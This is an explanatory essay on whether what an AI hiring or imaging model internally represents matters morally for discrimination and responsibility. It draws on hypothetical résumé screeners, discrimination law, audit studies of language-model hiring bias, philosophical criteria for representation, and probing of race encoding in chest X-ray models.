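# Whether it matters morally what an AI model represents: fairness, responsibility and the evidence from inside the model

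## Why the inside of a model might matter morally

Employers, banks and courts use AI models to score people, such as applicants for a job or a loan and defendants awaiting bail. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers, and virtually all of the Fortune 500, use AI tools when they hire. Two such models can reject the same share of a racial group while computing different things. One might infer each applicant's race and mark some applicants down for it, while the other counts years of experience. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether that difference affects how fair the decisions are and who is responsible for them.

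### Three résumé screeners

Three hypothetical screeners, A, B and C, are neural networks that score résumés. The employer interviews every applicant whose score clears a threshold. Each screener assesses 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants and selects 300 of the Black applicants (30%) and 400 of the White applicants (40%).

Screener A infers race from applicants' names and lowers the scores of those it classes as Black. Screener B also carries information about race, drawn from names and other cues in the text, but nothing later in its computation uses it. Its gap comes entirely from years of continuous employment, and the Black applicants in this pool have fewer of those years on average. Screener C's developers never gave it race labels, but in training it learned to compute an internal quantity from postcode, college and club membership, and its score depends on that quantity. Someone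 guessing applicants' race from the quantity alone would be right for 95% of them, or about 1,900 of the 2,000.

### Layers and activations

A neural network is a calculation done in steps called layers. The résumé goes in as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies and adds those numbers, using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the second layer. Each later layer does the same with its own weights, until the last layer produces the score. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input.

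Real activations can run to thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how A differs from B. Let *e* rise with years of continuous employment, and let *r* be 1 if the applicant's name is commoner among Black Americans and 0 otherwise. Suppose both networks compute *e* and *r* at some layer, and then:

- Screener A: score = *e* − 2*r*
- Screener B: score = *e* + 0 × *r*

Both networks *encode* race, meaning that someone who saw only their activations could predict it, and could do so equally well in each. But the number *r* affects applicants' chances only in A. To *represent* race, a network must also use that information in its task and be capable of getting race wrong in a given case. A meets this definition, since it will mark down a White applicant whose name it misclassifies. B does not meet it, and C is hard to classify.

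### Direct and indirect discrimination

A protected attribute is a trait that law or morality limits as a basis for decisions. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* (2010) lists nine, including race, sex, age and disability. Under the Act, an employer discriminates directly by treating someone less favourably because of such a trait, which US lawyers call disparate treatment. An employer discriminates indirectly by applying a rule to everyone that puts people who share the trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the rule is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. The US term for this is disparate impact. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, reduces the issue for any screening device to one question: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

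At first look, A discriminates directly, and B discriminates indirectly if the job doesn't really require unbroken employment. On one influential account, the difference depends on representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes an employer who fires everyone under 5′10″. More women than men lose their jobs, and their sex helps to explain why, but no representation of anyone as a woman is part of the explanation. If one were, the discrimination would be direct. Intention does not determine whether discrimination is direct or indirect. A manager with an unconscious bias can discriminate directly without meaning to, and a misogynist can choose the height rule precisely because it removes women. So pointing out that networks have no intentions is not enough to dismiss the question about AI.

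The height rule also shows why C is hard to classify. Suppose every woman were under 5′10″ and every man over it. The rule would pick out exactly the women while still representing only height. The philosophers Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen think such a case is neither direct nor indirect discrimination, and call it "non-direct". C's internal mixture, at 95%, is close to a perfect stand-in of this kind. However, this account of the boundary concerns representations in a human mind, and it is debatable whether numbers in a network can play the same role.

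### What outcome statistics and audits can detect

The three screeners have identical selection rates, so those rates cannot be used to distinguish them. Other statistics take later outcomes into account, but people disagree about which of these to use. The best-known dispute is over COMPAS, a tool that many US states use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and which does not base its predictions on race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants. Yet Black and White defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, computer scientists then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot have both equal error rates and equal reoffending rates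 at each score, except in highly unusual circumstances. Error rates might well differ between A, B and C, but they are calculated from scores, group membership and later results, so a difference would not show which screener was marking people down for their race.

Researchers use paired-application audits to test whether a protected attribute such as race itself affects a decision. They submit two applications that differ only in signals of that attribute, usually the name, and compare the responses. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago this way and found that distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones. A later study by Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points, again in favour of White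 names.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told fourteen language models to act as hiring managers and answer yes or no to a phone screen. For each of some 6,000 real entry-level job postings, they built four pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, but with one White name and one Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points of the total. None of the thirteen newer models favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing so many models. The other four showed no clear difference. The three imagined screeners therefore have the same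 direction of bias as human employers and one old model, while current models more often favour Black names.

An auditor who ran this test on the three screeners would catch A, because swapping the name lowers A's score and puts some applicants near the threshold below it. B and C give both members of every pair the same score, because the two share the same employment record, postcode, college and list of clubs.

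| Screener | Selected, Black / White | Can someone predict race from its activations? | Does changing only the name change the score? | What produces the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 40% | Yes | Yes | Race inferred from the name |
| B | 30% / 40% | Yes | No | Years of continuous employment |
| C | 30% / 40% | Yes, with 95% accuracy | No | A mixture of postcode, college and clubs |

Even for A, the audit needs some care. A network may react to one name for reasons unconnected with race (a lender's model could mark down every Jamila because a few Jamilas in its training data happened to default), so auditors use many names. The setting matters too, because a model that shows no bias on a bare prompt may show it in a real hiring process. When Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added company names, descriptions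 of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates, differences of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates.

An auditor might try to catch C by varying the postcode, college and clubs along with the name, and C's score would move. But a college is also evidence of training. If the auditor may change it, it is hard to see why the employment record should stay fixed, and changing that would move B's score too. Someone has to decide beforehand which features are signals of race and which are qualifications. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubt that anyone can separate the two cleanly. Their example is a model that favours mathematics graduates for programming jobs. If part of what it is to be male in a given society is to be steered towards mathematics, then the model still uses information about sex, even without sex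 labels. Naftali Weinberger replies that researchers can still study the effects of the *signals* of race and sex, which is roughly what an audit by names does.

### Two starting points

Some people would compare the screeners only by their outcomes. An applicant loses the same interview whether A, B or C turns them away, and the Black applicants as a group end up 100 places behind in every case. If all that matters is the lost work and the wider pattern of disadvantage it contributes to, the numbers inside the network are irrelevant. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on choosing metrics for AI impact assessments, notes that a separate measure of a procedure is superfluous if all anyone needs to know about the procedure is the kind of outcome it leads to. The paper presents this as one possible position and leaves open whether it is right. The position also has a practical advantage,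 because counting decisions is much easier than interpreting activations.

Others think people can object morally to the grounds of a decision as well as to its result. The applicant whom A rejects can complain that her race counted against her, while the applicant whom B rejects can complain that unbroken employment is a poor predictor of job performance, or that people like her have had less chance to stay employed without a break. These complaints are different even if they are equally serious. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes a similar point about auditing, that two models with identical distributions of predictions may judge demographic groups on entirely different criteria, which outcome measures will not detect. The paper also cites research in which people accepted unfavourable decisions more readily when they believed the process was fair. This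 is evidence about what people will accept, but they can believe a process is fair when it isn't.

Both papers draw on the philosopher John Rawls, but in different ways. *Fairness of Explanations* uses his idea of pure procedural justice, on which a just outcome is whatever a just process produces. *Measuring the right thing* reads him as making the justice of a process depend partly on its outcomes. The underlying disagreement is about whether there is a right answer to who should get a job interview, independent of how the employer decides. If there is, the procedure is a means of finding that answer; otherwise, the morality of the decision depends mostly on the procedure itself.

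Someone who cares only about outcomes can still use a model's inner workings as evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. If the screeners were moved to a city where Black and White applicants have equally long employment records, B's gap would close, A's would remain, and C's would depend on how postcodes and colleges correlate with race there. These differences could not be predicted from the original selection rates alone. Both sides can therefore agree that inner workings help to predict harm. They disagree about whether inner workings matter morally when all the outcomes, present and future, are the same.

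### Questions of fact, content and morality

People arguing about a particular system often treat several questions as one. What a network encodes and which of the things it encodes affect its output are questions of fact. Researchers study the first with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a trait from the network's activations. They study the second with interventions, in which they deliberately change activations and see whether the output changes. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that demographics influenced the hiring decisions of 29 language models, favoring Black and female candidates and disadvantaging disabled ones, and traces the pattern to how the models encode those traits.

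What an internal quantity represents is a question of content. Two people could agree on every number in screener C and still disagree about whether its mixture of postcode, college and clubs represents race, social class, or a crude estimate of ability that happens to correlate with race. Whether the decision is unfair, and how seriously, is a moral question that depends on the answers to questions of fact and content. Inferring that a model discriminates by race because race can be predicted from its activations skips the factual question of whether the score depends on that information and, in a case like C, the question of what the information represents. Inferring that a model is fair because it was never given data on race skips the same questions.

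The lawsuit against Workday, a company that sells hiring software, raises this problem. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools can screen out applicants on "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. In June 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, refused to dismiss that claim, which lets it go forward without deciding whether it is true. Workday answers, according to Claims Journal, that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". That could be true of the software's inputs without refuting the allegation, because the parties would still disagree about whether an employment gap is a qualification or a sign of illness. Screener B's criterion, years of continuous employment, raises the same problem. It looks the least objectionable of the three with respect to race, but for an applicant who stopped work for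 cancer treatment, it is partly a record of a disability.

### The model, its developer and its deployer

If one of these screeners treats people unfairly, responsibility might fall on the developer who built it, on the deployer (here, the employer who uses it), or conceivably on the model. Workday says its tools make no hiring decisions, which would leave those decisions with its customers. In court, the company argued separately that California's anti-discrimination laws do not apply when it screens people outside the state for jobs elsewhere. Judge Lin rejected this argument, finding that Workday could be liable under state law because it allegedly took part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters.

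Having a human make the final decision does not necessarily clear the employer of responsibility, because that person may follow a biased recommendation. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés alongside a simulated AI with racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Responsibility also depends on what each party could have known. A developer can examine the activations of its own network, whereas an employer who buys the service may see little more than a score. With screener C, nobody at either the developer or the employer chose race as a criterion.

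*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI system as "intending" to be fair if, in its internal model of the world, changing a person's group would not change the value it expects from its decision. On that basis, the paper calls it conceivable that people could hold AIs morally accountable for unfairness. Screener A, which subtracts a number when it classes a name as Black, is very different from such a system. The philosopher Linda Eggert argues that machines lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. A network could represent race very accurately and still lack this ability.

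## What it takes for a network to represent a trait

Screener A represents race because it encodes race, uses that information in its task and could get an applicant's race wrong. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding took these three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and turned them into tests researchers can run on a language model. Harding calls them Information, Use and Misrepresentation, and offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition.

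### Harding's three criteria

Harding imagines giving GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, the sentence "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and asking who was unwell. The model answers that the patient was, but when "she" is replaced with "he", it answers that the doctor was. One natural explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male. The criteria set out what must be true for that explanation to be correct.

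The information condition requires that the model's activations carry information about the doctor's gender. If they carried none, nothing inside the model could have the role that the explanation gives to gender. The use condition requires that the model draw on this information when it answers. A model can meet the first condition without meeting the second. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that researchers can successfully probe a state that has no causal role in a network's behaviour.

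Misrepresentation requires that the activations could in principle be wrong about the trait. Harding includes this condition because people often want to explain a model's failures, usually to fix them. Suppose that BERT, an older language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some part of BERT represents parts of speech and got this one wrong.

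All of these claims concern components of a model. Philosophers call representation by a component subpersonal, and contrast it with what a whole person believes or thinks. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the subconscious cognitive map and the feature detector as standard cases. Part of someone's visual system can represent the edge of a table without the person having any belief about edges. Similarly, if a layer of screener A represents an applicant as Black, it does not follow that A believes the applicant is Black, which would take more, or that A has any attitude towards Black people.

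### Vehicle and content

On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle of the representation and the layout of the streets is its content. In a network, the vehicle is a set of internal numbers and the content is whatever those numbers are about. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for researchers who study the insides of AI models, notes that they use the word "feature" for both. They write about features connected by weights, which must be inside the network, and about features such as a dog's snout, which is in the picture. "C's race feature" is ambiguous in the same way, and a researcher who finds a number in screener C still has to find out what it is about.

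Harding argues that the vehicle is the whole pattern of activations across the inputs that make up the task, rather than one applicant's activation. A swimmer learns nothing from a raised flag unless she knows when the lifeguards raise it and when they take it down. Likewise, a value of 0.7 in one applicant's activation is uninformative until someone knows how that value varies between applicants of different races. A single activation therefore carries information only relative to a way of decoding it, such as a probe.

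### The tests in words and symbols

For Information, the test is to find a successful probe, meaning one whose average error on inputs it has not seen falls below a chosen threshold. Write *Z* for the trait, *h* for the activation and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The information that activations carry about the trait is the uncertainty that they remove:

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*)

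Half of the screeners' applicants are Black and half are White, so H(*Z*) is 1 bit. Guesses of an applicant's race based on screener C's quantity are right 95% of the time, which leaves at most 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The quantity therefore carries at least 0.71 bits of information about race.

For Use, researchers apply an ablating intervention, *a*, which reduces the information about the trait in one activation. Let *g*(*h*) be the probabilities that a probe assigns to the possible values of the trait. The intervention has to leave the probe less certain:

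H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*))

The model uses the information if removing it makes the model's output worse at the task "in an expected way". A referee of Harding's paper gave an example of a change that doesn't count. A model has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb, and gives 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If the ablation removes information about whether the subject is singular, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model instead puts 99% on "was", its output may be worse, but "was" is still singular, so the change isn't evidence that the model was using that information.

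This test needs more than one probe. Researchers can see every multiplication in the later layers without knowing how those layers decode gender or race, so a probe is only a guess at the method. Harding therefore asks that the ablation reduce the certainty of every successful probe that is a plausible guess. One version of the paper requires these probes to be linear (to work by weighted sums) if the later layers are linear. A later draft suggests linear probes even for non-linear networks, because there is evidence that these networks may also decode information linearly, and adds a preference for small probes.

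Some restriction of this kind is necessary. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues that, under minimal conditions, every network implements every algorithm if researchers may use any mapping between the network's states and the algorithm's. With a contrived enough mapping, researchers could find almost any step of an algorithm in almost any model.

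For Misrepresentation, researchers apply a correcting intervention, which moves the probe's probabilities closer to the true ones, *p*. With D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

D(*p* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < D(*p* ‖ *g*(*h*))

If the output then improves in an expected way, the original activation misrepresented the trait. Researchers would move BERT's activation for "waltzes" towards "noun" and see whether BERT became more likely to accept the sentence. The doctor example is slightly odd because the sentence never gives the doctor's gender. The correct probabilities are arguably about even, and a model corrected towards them should become less confident about who was unwell.

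### Keeping everything else unchanged

Both interventions must leave the rest of the activation as it was. Harding's control condition puts this in terms of probes for other traits. If *k* is any plausible, successful probe for another trait, then its probabilities should barely move:

D(*k*(*h*) ‖ *k*(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0

Without this condition, a researcher could easily credit the wrong trait. Suppose BERT has to fill in the verb in "The man with the children … at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher removes some of the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT loses its preference. But the intervention may also have damaged the activation's information about the sentence's grammatical structure, which could be the real cause of the change. In a hiring model, an attempt to remove information about race could also damage information about applicants' education.

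The condition is hard to meet, partly because nobody can train a probe for every trait, so researchers have to choose which ones to check. The same activations also carry information about many traits, and if there are more traits than activations, the directions that linear probes read have to overlap. Traits are also correlated with each other, so a change that makes race harder to predict will often make neighbourhood harder to predict too.

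Harding suggests making the smallest change that works, comparing its side effects with those of random changes of the same size, and testing on inputs where one of the correlated traits is present without the other. The control condition is then an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees. These measures may sometimes fail because the traits were correlated in the training data. Harding says there may then be no fact about which trait the activations represent.

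### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman accepts something close to Information and Use but rejects the third criterion, the possibility of error. The argument is that a representation's accuracy does not by itself explain success or failure, because the result also depends on how the system uses the representation. If a map of Toronto shows the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong, a driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down may reliably get lost.

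The examples count against a simple link between error and failure. They count less against Harding's requirement, which is only that error be possible. The bad map of Toronto meets that requirement, since it is plainly wrong about the side streets. Yetman's other objection, that Harding defines representation relative to one task, is stronger. A map of Toronto helps to explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other. Yetman would define representation by a system's reliable behaviour in relation to the trait across many tasks, whether or not that behaviour succeeds.

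Geiger and colleagues keep the criterion but point out a complication. They consider a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the relation in the first pair (same or different) matches the relation in the second. Suppose one internal part registers "same" for a pair of different objects, and the network gives the wrong answer. The part seems to have misrepresented the pair, but we could also describe it as tracking "same, or else this one odd pair", in which case it made no mistake. Calling this an error requires preferring the simpler description to the more accurate one. Geiger and colleagues think this can be reasonable if the simpler description better predicts what the network will do with new inputs.

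Screener A's number *r* raises the same problem. For a White applicant whose name is more common among Black Americans, *r* is wrong if it represents race but correct if it represents names.

### What fixes the content

If a horse seen in poor light sets off the same brain state as a dog, why does that state represent dogs rather than dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light? The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that no amount of correlation can solve it, since the state correlates with both.

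Teleosemantics, an influential family of theories, holds that what a state represents depends on its function. A heart both pumps blood and makes noise, but pumping blood is its function because that is why hearts exist. Likewise, a brain state represents whatever it evolved to help the animal respond to. Networks are trained rather than evolved, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the network's error during training. On this account, if screener A learned from the decisions of managers who met the applicants and marked down Black ones, then *r* became part of the calculation because names are evidence of race, and so *r* is about race.

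A theory based on history has odd consequences, though. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of a man. On a strict historical theory, the duplicate's brain states represent nothing. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce A's exact weights, the resulting screener would reject the same people by the same calculation, yet it would not represent anyone's race. That is hard to accept for anyone who thinks representation matters morally. Landau and Keren favour a milder view from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, on which the duplicate's states acquire content once it begins to learn from feedback. But the randomly generated screener might never learn after it is installed, so its states might never acquire content.

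It is also unclear what function training gives language models. They first learn to predict missing words, and *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it hard to identify a function in that stage that involves the world beyond text. On that view, a language model might represent how people write about Black applicants without representing anyone's race. Later training on human feedback could give models a function that involves the world, a possibility that *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) considers. Harding mostly avoids the issue by stipulating the task. A screener trained on real hiring decisions is more clearly connected to real people than a general text predictor is.

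Other philosophers base their accounts of representation on shared structure. When researchers gave language models the names of colours, the similarities between the resulting activations partly mirrored the similarities between the colours. Williams (2025) warns in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such correspondences are too common to establish representation on their own. The model must also use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. Even then, its activations may match one structure only because they match another. For example, a screener's activations could mirror a city's racial geography only because they mirror its house prices.

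### Doubts about human concepts in networks

Race, class and competence are human concepts, and a network may divide up its inputs in other ways. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions much like Information and Use: a part of the model must become active when the concept applies, and removing that part must take away what the concept contributes to the prediction. Freiesleben finds little evidence that single units in image classifiers meet both. In one well-known study, the best examples of supposed concept detectors overlapped by only about 30% with the image regions that people had labelled with the concept, and any overlap above 4% counted as a match. As many as 37 units in one network matched "airplane". In follow-up work, removing units lowered the network's performance on a class by about 8% on average.

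These results are evidence against concepts being stored in single units, but not against Harding's account, on which the vehicle can be a pattern spread over a whole layer. Freiesleben accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that people do not use, such as textures typical of sweaters. Freiesleben also warns that testing for concepts by example can mislead. If the basketballs are the only orange things in a set of pictures, a researcher looking for the concept "basketball" may find "orange" instead.

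Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, compares trained networks to highly idealised scientific models, which can help predict a fluid's flow even though most of their parts correspond to nothing in the fluid. On this view, a network as a whole may represent job applicants without any part of it representing a particular trait. This is a reason to demand evidence for each claim about a component, but it does not show that such evidence could never be found.

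A more radical objection is that language models represent nothing and only retrieve memorised patterns. Yetman replies by citing a network trained on sequences of Othello moves without being given the rules. When researchers retrained it with a quarter of the possible games missing, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% before. Many of the positions it faced would have been missing from a table of memorised games.

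### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan is a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content. Egan argues in the *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that calling a state a representation does not presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about, and that the same state could have had a different content or none. On this view, scientists who describe a brain state as "about" faces are picking out a real cause of behaviour and adding a gloss that suits their purposes. Egan has also argued that Shea's theory contains a pragmatic element that Shea did not recognise. Shea (2019) answers this criticism, among others, in the replies to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*.

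If Egan is right, there is no further fact about whether screener C's quantity is really about race. A lawyer looking for discrimination and an engineer looking for bugs could each be justified in describing it differently. This would be awkward for a moral theory that makes the wrongness of a decision depend on what a model represents, because the wrongness would then depend partly on the purposes of whoever describes the model. But there would still be a difference between A and B, because changing *r* changes A's scores and not B's, however anyone describes it.

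### The three screeners

Suppose that each screener was trained to reproduce some employer's past decisions, and that a good output is one that matches them. The managers whose decisions A was trained on had met the applicants and penalised Black ones. Someone could predict race from the *r* in A's score, *e* − 2*r*, so A meets Information. If researchers replace *r* with 0.5 for everybody, every score becomes *e* − 1, the penalty disappears and A matches the managers' decisions less well, as one would expect, so A also meets Use. Now suppose the threshold is 5 and a White applicant with *e* = 6 has a name that gives *r* = 1. A scores him at 4 and rejects him. A has misrepresented his race, since the managers knew that he was White, and correcting *r* to 0 raises his score to 6 and makes A's decision match theirs.

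The result of Harding's test depends on how A's task is defined. If a good output were one that predicted actual job performance, and race had no bearing on performance, then removing *r* would make A better. Read literally, Harding's test would imply that A was not using race to perform its task, even though people were losing interviews because of their race. Yetman's version avoids this result by testing whether the information reliably drives behaviour, regardless of whether the behaviour is good, so it seems the better test for questions about discrimination.

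B meets Information and fails Use, because no change to *r* can affect its score. This verdict depends on the control condition, which holds employment history fixed. Since *e* tracks continuous employment, which is shorter on average for the pool's Black applicants, it carries a little information about race. Erasing every trace of race from B's activations would therefore alter *e* as well. Without the control, B's scores would change, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that B had been using race.

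C easily meets Information, since it carries at least 0.71 of a possible 1 bit about race. Its score depends on the quantity that carries this information, so C also meets Use if researchers relax the control condition. They cannot apply the condition strictly because that quantity presumably also carries information about social class, and any change that makes race harder to read from it is likely to affect the information about class too.

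The best evidence would come from the roughly 100 applicants whose race the quantity gets wrong. If the managers whom C imitates treated these applicants according to their race, correcting the quantity towards their true race should bring C's decisions closer to the managers', and we could reasonably say that C had misrepresented their race. If the managers cared about colleges and clubs instead, the same correction should move C's decisions further from theirs. The managers may have cared about both, and then the three criteria could leave it indeterminate whether C's quantity is about race.

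## Reading a trait from a network's activations

Researchers test whether a network encodes race by training a probe on its activations and measuring how well the probe predicts the race of people outside the probe's training data. The method takes little compute, but it's easy to read too much into a high score. Most of the evidence comes from medical imaging, because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of X-rays along with patients' recorded race. Researchers have argued since 2022 about what probes on those images prove.

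### From activations to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to probe screener B. She runs all 2,000 résumés through the network and records the activation at one layer for each. She labels every activation with the applicant's self-reported race, then trains the probe on 1,500 of the applicants and keeps the other 500 for testing. The simplest common probe is linear, and turns a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation into a probability that the applicant is Black. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and training changes only the probe's weights.

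The researcher has to test the probe on held-out applicants. If an activation contains more numbers than there are training applicants, a linear probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if she assigned them by tossing a coin. If a hospital has several X-rays of one patient, all of them must go in either the training set or the test set, or the probe may score well by recognising the patient.

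Accuracy is a poor measure when one group is much larger. In a pool that is 90% White, a probe that always predicts "White" is right 90% of the time. Imaging studies therefore usually report the AUROC (or AUC), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen member of the group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

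### The information bound

A probe's loss on one applicant is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that applicant's true group. A probe that always gives the true group 76% has a loss of about 0.4 bits, and one that always answers 50% has a loss of 1 bit. If L is the average loss, then

I(*Z*; *h*) ≥ H(*Z*) − L

Harding relies on this bound to turn a successful probe into a test of the Information criterion. The derivation is short. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the average loss into two parts:

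L = H(*Z* | *h*) + D

H(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty about race that remains once the activations are known. D is the average divergence between the true probabilities of race given the activations and the probe's probabilities. Since D is never negative, L is at least as large as H(*Z* | *h*), so replacing H(*Z* | *h*) with L in the definition of information can lower the result but never raise it.

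With two equal groups, H(*Z*) is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.4 bits shows that the activations carry at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits of information about group membership. If a better probe gets the loss down to 0.3 bits, the minimum rises to 0.7, although the activations haven't changed. The minimum also depends on the proportion of each group in the pool. If only 10% of applicants were Black, H(*Z*) would be 0.47 bits, and the same loss of 0.4 would guarantee only 0.07. These calculations assume that the average loss on the 500 test applicants is close to the average for the whole population.

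Pimentel and colleagues also point out that processing can lose information but never add it, so a network's activations cannot contain more information about race than the résumé or X-ray the network was given. Training can only make that information easier or harder to extract.

### Recorded race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that X-rays contain a lot of information about a patient's race. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays, then tested them on unseen patients from the same collection and on the other collections. They did the same for other body parts and types of scan. On data from outside the training collection, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists had generally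 assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from such images.

Gichoya and colleagues tested the likeliest correlates of race that the networks might have been detecting. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61, and a model given age, sex, disease and body shape together reached 0.65. The networks still did well when the researchers filtered the images until no anatomy was visible, and did better than chance on images of 4 × 4 pixels. The study did not identify what the networks were detecting. Part of the answer may be how hospitals take the X-rays. Later work, reviewed in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), found that the view from which an X-ray is taken contributes a good deal.

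*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for heart ultrasound. Networks predicted age and sex accurately from the videos, including at a second institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The researchers' experiments suggested that the networks were predicting conditions that are more common in some racial groups and inferring race from those. Testing at another hospital can help catch this, since the correlations may be different there, but it won't reveal a correlation that holds at both hospitals.

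Another check is to compare only patients with the same diagnosis. In tests of *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding demographic signals in medical images, some of the signal remained after this check. But three of the detection methods flagged everything, and of the other ten, only about three on average detected race in one of the main X-ray collections.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to identify race, so their main result is about what information the images contain. They also found that they could predict race from the activations of a network trained only to detect disease. They concluded from this that such networks might be using race, but that inference is much weaker than the one about the images.

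### When the probe does the learning

If a layer of a hiring model only passed on the applicant's first name, a probe trained on that layer could still predict race quite well. It could learn from its labels that the name Jamal is more common among Black Americans. The connection between the name and race would then be in the probe, since the network contributed only the name.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They also set a control task, in which they gave each word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training could help with these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network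 probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and they could raise it by making the probe smaller. For a hiring model, the equivalent would be to toss a coin for each first name and see whether the probe can learn the results.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that simpler probes are better. They argue that researchers who want to measure information should use the best probe they can find, because it gives the tightest bound, and that learning the task is no different from finding the information. This is right about information, but people probe networks for different reasons. Someone worried that an outsider could extract applicants' race from stored activations should try the most powerful probe available. There is more reason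 to prefer a simple probe when the concern is that a network's later layers use race, because those layers may be unable to recover information that only an elaborate probe can.

Neither kind of probe shows whether training made the information accessible or whether it was already easy to read from the input. To find out, researchers need to probe a second network for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares a trained language model with 100 copies whose weights are random. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model distinguished prompts that drew different kinds of response with up to 87% balanced accuracy. The same probe reached 72% on a small model that never gave those responses. Much of the score therefore came from the prompts themselves.

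Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) made comparisons of this kind for race in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained a network to detect 14 conditions, using chest X-rays of Asian, Black and White patients from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. They froze the network and replaced its last layer with a probe for race, then did the same with three other networks.

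| Network under the probe | AUROC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.79 |
| Trained to classify everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.67 |

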